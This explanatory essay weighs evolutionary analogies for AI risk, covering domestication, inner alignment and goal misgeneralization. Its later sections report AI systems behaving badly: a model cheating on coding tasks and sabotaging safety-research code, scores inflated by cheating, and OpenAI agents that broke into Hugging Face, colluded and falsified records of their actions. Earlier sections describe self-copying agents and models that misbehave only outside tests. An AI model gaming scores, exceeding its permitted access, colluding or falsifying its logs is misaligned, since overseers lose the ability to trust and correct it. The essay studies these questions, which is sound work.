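The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to Hendrycks in "The Selfish Machine?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024). They accept that AI development meets a minimal definition of natural selection. But they draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent agents with foresight direct a process, the less it resembles evolution in the wild.

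Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals. Selection often favors fear and aggression in wild animals, because they must find food, escape enemies and compete with rivals to reproduce. Owners decide which domestic animals reproduce, and they usually prefer docile ones. Similarly, if customers want obedient and reliable AI, even ruthless competition between firms may favor those traits.

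A Soviet experiment that began in 1959 shows how effective such selection can be. Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues bred silver foxes from the tamest animals in each generation. Within several generations, some foxes sought human contact and wagged their tails.

AI developers can design changes instead of waiting for useful mutations, so in that respect they have more control than Belyaev did. But Belyaev could easily see which foxes tried to bite, while a developer may not know how a model will behave outside its tests.

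### When domestication would fail

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision. Their survival would no longer depend on pleasing an owner, and selection would favor whatever helped them obtain computing power and avoid deletion.

Feral evolution would require AI systems to copy themselves, find somewhere to run and produce copies with heritable differences. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that agents built on two freely available language models had copied themselves, in 50 per cent of trials with one model and 90 per cent with the other, on a computer the researchers supplied. Exact copies also lack the heritable differences that selection needs, although an agent that rewrites its own code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, could supply them.

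Domestication could also fail while people remain in charge. If developers discard every model that misbehaves in a test, they keep the safe ones and any that misbehave only outside the test. Ofria's deletions had this effect on the programs in Avida.

Another problem is that owners may not want what is good for everyone else. People have bred dogs to fight, and bulldogs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. A company may want AI that keeps users online for as long as possible, and an army may want AI that kills. The domestication argument gives reason to expect AI that suits its developers and customers, but that AI may still harm other people.

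The number of developers matters too, because a feral population could start with a single escape. If each of 20 developers had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of letting a self-copying system escape, the chance of at least one escape would be about 33 per cent a year.

In a 2025 article in *PNAS*, Paul Rainey, who helped run the *Pseudomonas* experiment, and Michael Hochberg asked whether humans and AI could become so dependent on each other that they formed a new evolutionary individual. AI would then be neither wild nor domestic. They present the idea as speculation, but something similar happened when free-living bacteria became mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food. If groups of people and their AI systems succeeded or failed together, selection would tend to remove AI that weakened its own group, but it could still favor AI that harmed rival groups.

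## Human evolution as a model of AI training

Competition in the market affects which finished AI systems spread, but people also use evolution to predict how training will shape a single system. Natural selection favored traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet it produced people who care about many other things and often choose to have few children or none. Training an AI to get a high score may likewise produce a system that pursues something other than the score.

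### The argument in steps

1. Natural selection favored genes whose carriers left more descendants.
2. For most of human history, people who sought food, sex and status tended to leave more descendants.
3. Selection therefore produced people who want these things for their own sake. Few people want above all to spread their genes.
4. Conditions later changed, and the wants no longer had the same effects. People use contraception, and many eat more sugar than is good for them.
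5. Developers train an AI by adjusting it again and again to improve a score under particular conditions.
6. The AI may therefore come to want something that merely went along with a high score in training, and it may continue to pursue that thing when the two come apart.

A single example is enough to show that such a mismatch can happen. To establish that one is likely in AI, the argument's defenders must also show that training resembles evolution in whatever respects caused the mismatch in humans.

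### From taste buds to trained networks

An early version of the argument, Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), concerned organisms rather than AI training. Its title came from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who had written that it is better to think of organisms as carrying out their adaptations than as trying to maximise fitness. Yudkowsky's main example was the human taste for sugar and fat, which led people to scarce and valuable food fifty thousand years ago. The taste has not changed, although sugar and fat are now cheap and often harmful. He compared this to a screwdriver, which does not reshape itself to fit a different kind of screw, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind.

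*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did all the searching. Many trained networks are not optimizers either. A network that labels photographs, for example, generally does not search for anything.

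Training could also produce a network that makes plans and chooses among them. The base objective is the score that training uses to shape such a network, and the "mesa-objective" is whatever the network uses to choose its actions. Hubinger and colleagues compare natural selection to the training process and human brains to networks of this kind. Their example of a mismatch between the two objectives is a person's decision not to have children.

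They also give a non-biological example, in which developers train an AI to reach the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. An AI that seeks doors and an AI that seeks red things get the same score in every maze, so no amount of training on these mazes can favor one over the other. If the developers later use a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first AI will go to the door and the second to the chair.

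The score may fail to capture what the developers intended, which Hubinger and colleagues call a problem of outer alignment. The network may also pursue something other than the score, which they call a problem of inner alignment. They use human evolution as an analogy for the second problem. In a footnote, they say they do not expect the analogy to withstand close scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can exist.

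Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of their examples is the sweetener sucralose, which people enjoy even though it provides almost no energy. They draw a much stronger conclusion than Hubinger and colleagues did, arguing that developers using present methods cannot choose what a very capable AI will want, and that its aims would probably be incompatible with human survival.

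### What gradient descent does

Whether these comparisons work depends partly on how training changes a network. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and large language models have billions of them. Training usually starts with random parameter values. Developers define a "loss", a number that is low when the network does well at its task, so reducing it is equivalent to raising a score.

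The gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction, with larger moves where the slope is steeper, and then repeats. Suppose a network has only two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + 4y². If x is 3 and y is 1, the loss is 13, and the slopes are 6 for x and 8 for y. Subtracting a tenth of each slope from its parameter changes x to 2.4 and y to 0.2, which reduces the loss to 5.92.

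A random mutation does not use this information. Suppose a mutation adds an independent random number, typically of size σ, to each of d parameters. By Pythagoras's theorem, the whole step is about σ√d long. But only one direction out of d is directly downhill, and the part of the step along that line is typically only about σ and points uphill half the time. The fraction of a random step that lies along the gradient is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.7 for two parameters, 0.1 for a hundred and 0.001 for a million.

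### When mutation and selection follow the gradient

Random mutation can still lead to the same place. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a simple procedure that changes one network:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter.
2. Measure the loss again.
3. Keep the change if the loss has not risen, and otherwise restore the old values.
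4. Repeat.

Every mutation has an equally likely mirror image that moves each parameter the opposite way. For very small mutations, if one of the pair lowers the loss, the other raises it. The procedure keeps the first and rejects the second, so the network tends to move downhill. Movements in other directions cancel out on average. As the mutations shrink toward zero, the average path over many runs approaches that of a form of gradient descent, and each run follows gradient descent plus random noise. The result also holds if the procedure sometimes accepts a mutation that raises the loss. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues found a similar match for mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

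Their formula also shows how much slower mutation is than gradient descent. On average, each trial lowers the loss by as much as a move of about 0.4σ straight downhill. With a million parameters, a mutation has a length of about 1,000σ, so it takes about 2,500 trials to match one gradient step of that length. Computing the gradient takes only a few times as much work as measuring the loss, which is a large part of why developers use gradient descent.

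This proof answers the objection that evolution cannot resemble training because mutation is blind and gradient descent is not. In gradient descent, the criterion itself determines each change. If we treat each updated network as the only offspring of the previous one, all of the improvement belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Blind variation followed by selection can still produce the same average result.

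However, the equivalence leaves out most of biology. It covers a single network with a fixed loss and tiny changes, while living populations have many members, lose most helpful mutations by chance and face changing conditions. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated methods, such as those with interacting populations or mutations in a network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The proof also covers only how the parameters change, not which goal a trained network learns. In the maze example, both methods could produce an AI that seeks red things.

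Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, offer another way to see gradient descent as selection. The random starting values provide a large pool of patterns, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. But this pool is provided only once, at the start. In evolution, new mutations keep arising in organisms that are already adapted, while a network that learns a new task tends to overwrite what it learned before.

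### A genome that builds a learner

Natural selection does not adjust a brain directly. It changes the frequencies of genes, the genes help to build a brain, and the brain then learns for decades. For this reason, Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, proposes a different comparison. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)

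| In humans | In the usual analogy | In Byrnes's analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Engineers writing the code |
| Genome | No clear counterpart | The code for training and running the AI |
| Learning during a lifetime | No clear counterpart | Training |
| How an adult thinks and acts | What the trained AI does | What the trained AI does |

Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that ancient and modern people are separate training runs of similar learners. Nobody alive today learned what to want on the ancient savannah. A child who grows up with ice cream learns to like it because eating it is rewarding. The usual story, in which our ancestors were "trained" in one environment and we now live in another, therefore does not provide an example of one trained system that behaves differently when its surroundings change.

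Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so none of them could have valued it, and selection cannot favor a trait that nobody has. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, which discusses honesty and kindness at length, so developers can try to attach the model's aims to concepts it already has.

The objection is a good reason not to use human contraception to predict how far an AI's aims will stray from its score, but it does not show that the aims will match the score. Byrnes thinks his comparison still leaves very difficult problems of inner alignment, and he does not know whether it makes safe AI easier or harder to build. Learning within a lifetime can also produce a mismatch. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them intense pleasure but killed someone they loved, even though pressing it would maximise the activity of their brain's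 reward system. Their refusal shows that a learner can come to value something other than its reward. A model may also understand what honesty is without being honest.

Pope's title refers to the "sharp left turn", a related prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept its behaviour in check stop working. People who expect this cite how quickly humans went from stone tools to computers. Pope attributes that speed to culture. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in the 20 years that natural selection takes to complete one round. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. If humans pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution, by his rough estimate.

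AI developers do not discard learning on this scale, so Pope sees no similar untapped source of progress for AI. To repeat the human leap by the same mechanism, developers would have to build a learner inside the training process with an objective that left out human values, give it billions of times as much optimizing power as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He accepts that progress could become very fast for another reason, if AI systems take over much of AI research, but we could learn little from the human case about how that would unfold.

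### Fitness as a measure of selection

The first step of the argument treats fitness as a score that evolution was trying to raise. Most biologists deny that evolution has goals, and some critics of the argument add that selection was never for fitness. If a breeder keeps the palest moths, we would say she is selecting for paleness, not fitness. Similarly, selection favored dark moths in sooty English cities, then light ones again when the air became cleaner. Fitness measures how strongly selection favors a trait, whichever trait that is.

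On this view, people have stayed quite close to what selection favored. They still enjoy sex, feel jealous and go to great lengths to protect their children. Modern contraception also has precedents, because people had long limited the size of their families by infanticide and neglect. Foragers have also tended to have fewer children than farmers, for whom children's labour is more valuable. A trained AI might stay even closer to what its training favored, because a developer can keep the way it scores an AI constant, whereas the conditions facing the moths changed.

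However, the argument does not need evolution to have a goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that otherwise criticises the argument, accepts that one can restate it by comparing natural selection to a loss function that humans do not want to minimise. In this version, the mismatch is between what determined which genes spread and what people care about.

Thinking about traits is still useful because it directs attention to what a score rewarded during training, but the score may not have rewarded only one trait. In the mazes with red doors, it rewarded seeking doors and seeking red things equally. An AI could therefore walk past a blue door and still be acting on a trait that training had favored.

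### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) argues that evolution succeeded with humans by its own measure, which he takes to be roughly the number of copies of human genes. He estimates that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence often led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of civilisations built by other species. He also notes that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, care about descendants for their own sake.

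Commenters on Cannell's essay replied that he had used the wrong measure. Selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the population grows. It would favor the distorting X chromosome in fruit flies, for example, even as the population ran out of males.

Cannell answers that selection among larger groups works against such genes, and that the choice of measure doesn't matter much because humans have flourished by any reasonable measure. The commenters are right about how selection works within a population, but Cannell has a point about the consequences, since a large mismatch between what people want and what selection favored has not so far led to extinction.

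This is only partly reassuring for a developer. Someone who designed humans to have as many descendants as possible would be delighted by the growth of the population so far, but worried that people who can choose how many children to have often choose fewer than they could raise. Selection may eventually favor people with a stronger desire for children, but that would take many generations. The developer of a powerful AI might have to find and correct a similar mismatch much sooner.

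### Correction by developers

Developers have another advantage over natural selection, because they can look for a mismatch and correct it. If they notice that an AI is seeking red things, they can add blue doors to the mazes. They can also study the network's internal workings, change the score or start again. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about the comparison with evolution, a character named Simplicia objects that experience contradicts the pessimists, since developers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and the networks learn to do them. Pope expects most existing methods of shaping an AI's behaviour to carry over as systems become more capable.

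But developers can correct only what they notice. If nobody thinks to test it with blue doors, an AI that seeks red things will pass every test. Repeated testing can also favor systems whose faults appear only outside the tests, as happened with the self-copying programs in Avida. How much protection inspection gives therefore depends on the particular system and tests, and human evolution offers no evidence about it.

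### What scoring produces in trained systems

Experiments have produced mismatches like the one in the red-door example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI to play a simple video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI often ignored it and ran skilfully to the far right.

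This result supports the claim that training on a score can produce a system that pursues something else, without relying on a comparison to evolution. It also supports the critics who emphasise correction, because placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. It does not show that the AI had an objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because the AI may just have learned a habit of running right.

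Language models have shown a different kind of failure. In a 2025 study from the AI company Anthropic, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks in which it could get full marks by cheating. The model learned to cheat and then behaved badly in other situations too, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared.

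Both sides can use this result. The same scoring rule led to different behaviour depending on the instructions, so a score does not fully determine what a model learns. But the developers could use the instructions to influence the outcome, and natural selection had no such means.

Cheating can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. The gap does not measure how often the model cheated, but it shows that the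 model could score much higher when it didn't have to do the tasks as intended.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

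METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the test was scored. They were less interested in stealing answers, since they had already worked out how to produce them. They believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, and they wanted to get past this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. Their written reasoning indicates that they knew the attack was outside their assigned task.

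This is almost the reverse of contraception. People who use contraception pursue something they enjoy instead of what selection favored, whereas the agents pursued a passing score instead of what OpenAI wanted from the test. The incident therefore looks more like a mismatch between the score and the developers' intentions than one between the score and the system's aims. It is strong evidence that scoring can go wrong dangerously, but weaker evidence for the particular mistake the evolutionary argument predicts.

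However, the agents did not only try to maximise their own scores. Some risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to provide information to the others. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". This may be because training had left them with aims related to the score but not identical to it, as the evolutionary argument would suggest. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its inquiry cannot confirm this explanation.

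The investigation also shows that inspection is useful but limited. METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, a far more direct source than anyone has for the motives of early humans. But the investigators studied these records after the attack, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7 per cent of the records, agents had successfully falsified some of their recorded actions, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

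Evidence of this kind is enough to show that a trained system can pursue something its developers did not intend, without the human case. Researchers can train many systems with different scores and instructions and compare the results, whereas human evolution happened once. Pope's objection matters most for questions that present experiments cannot answer, where the analogy is still tempting, such as what an AI would want if it became far more capable than it was in training. It matters there because humans gained their new abilities mainly by passing on what they had learned, and each new generation acquired its wants by growing up among the results.
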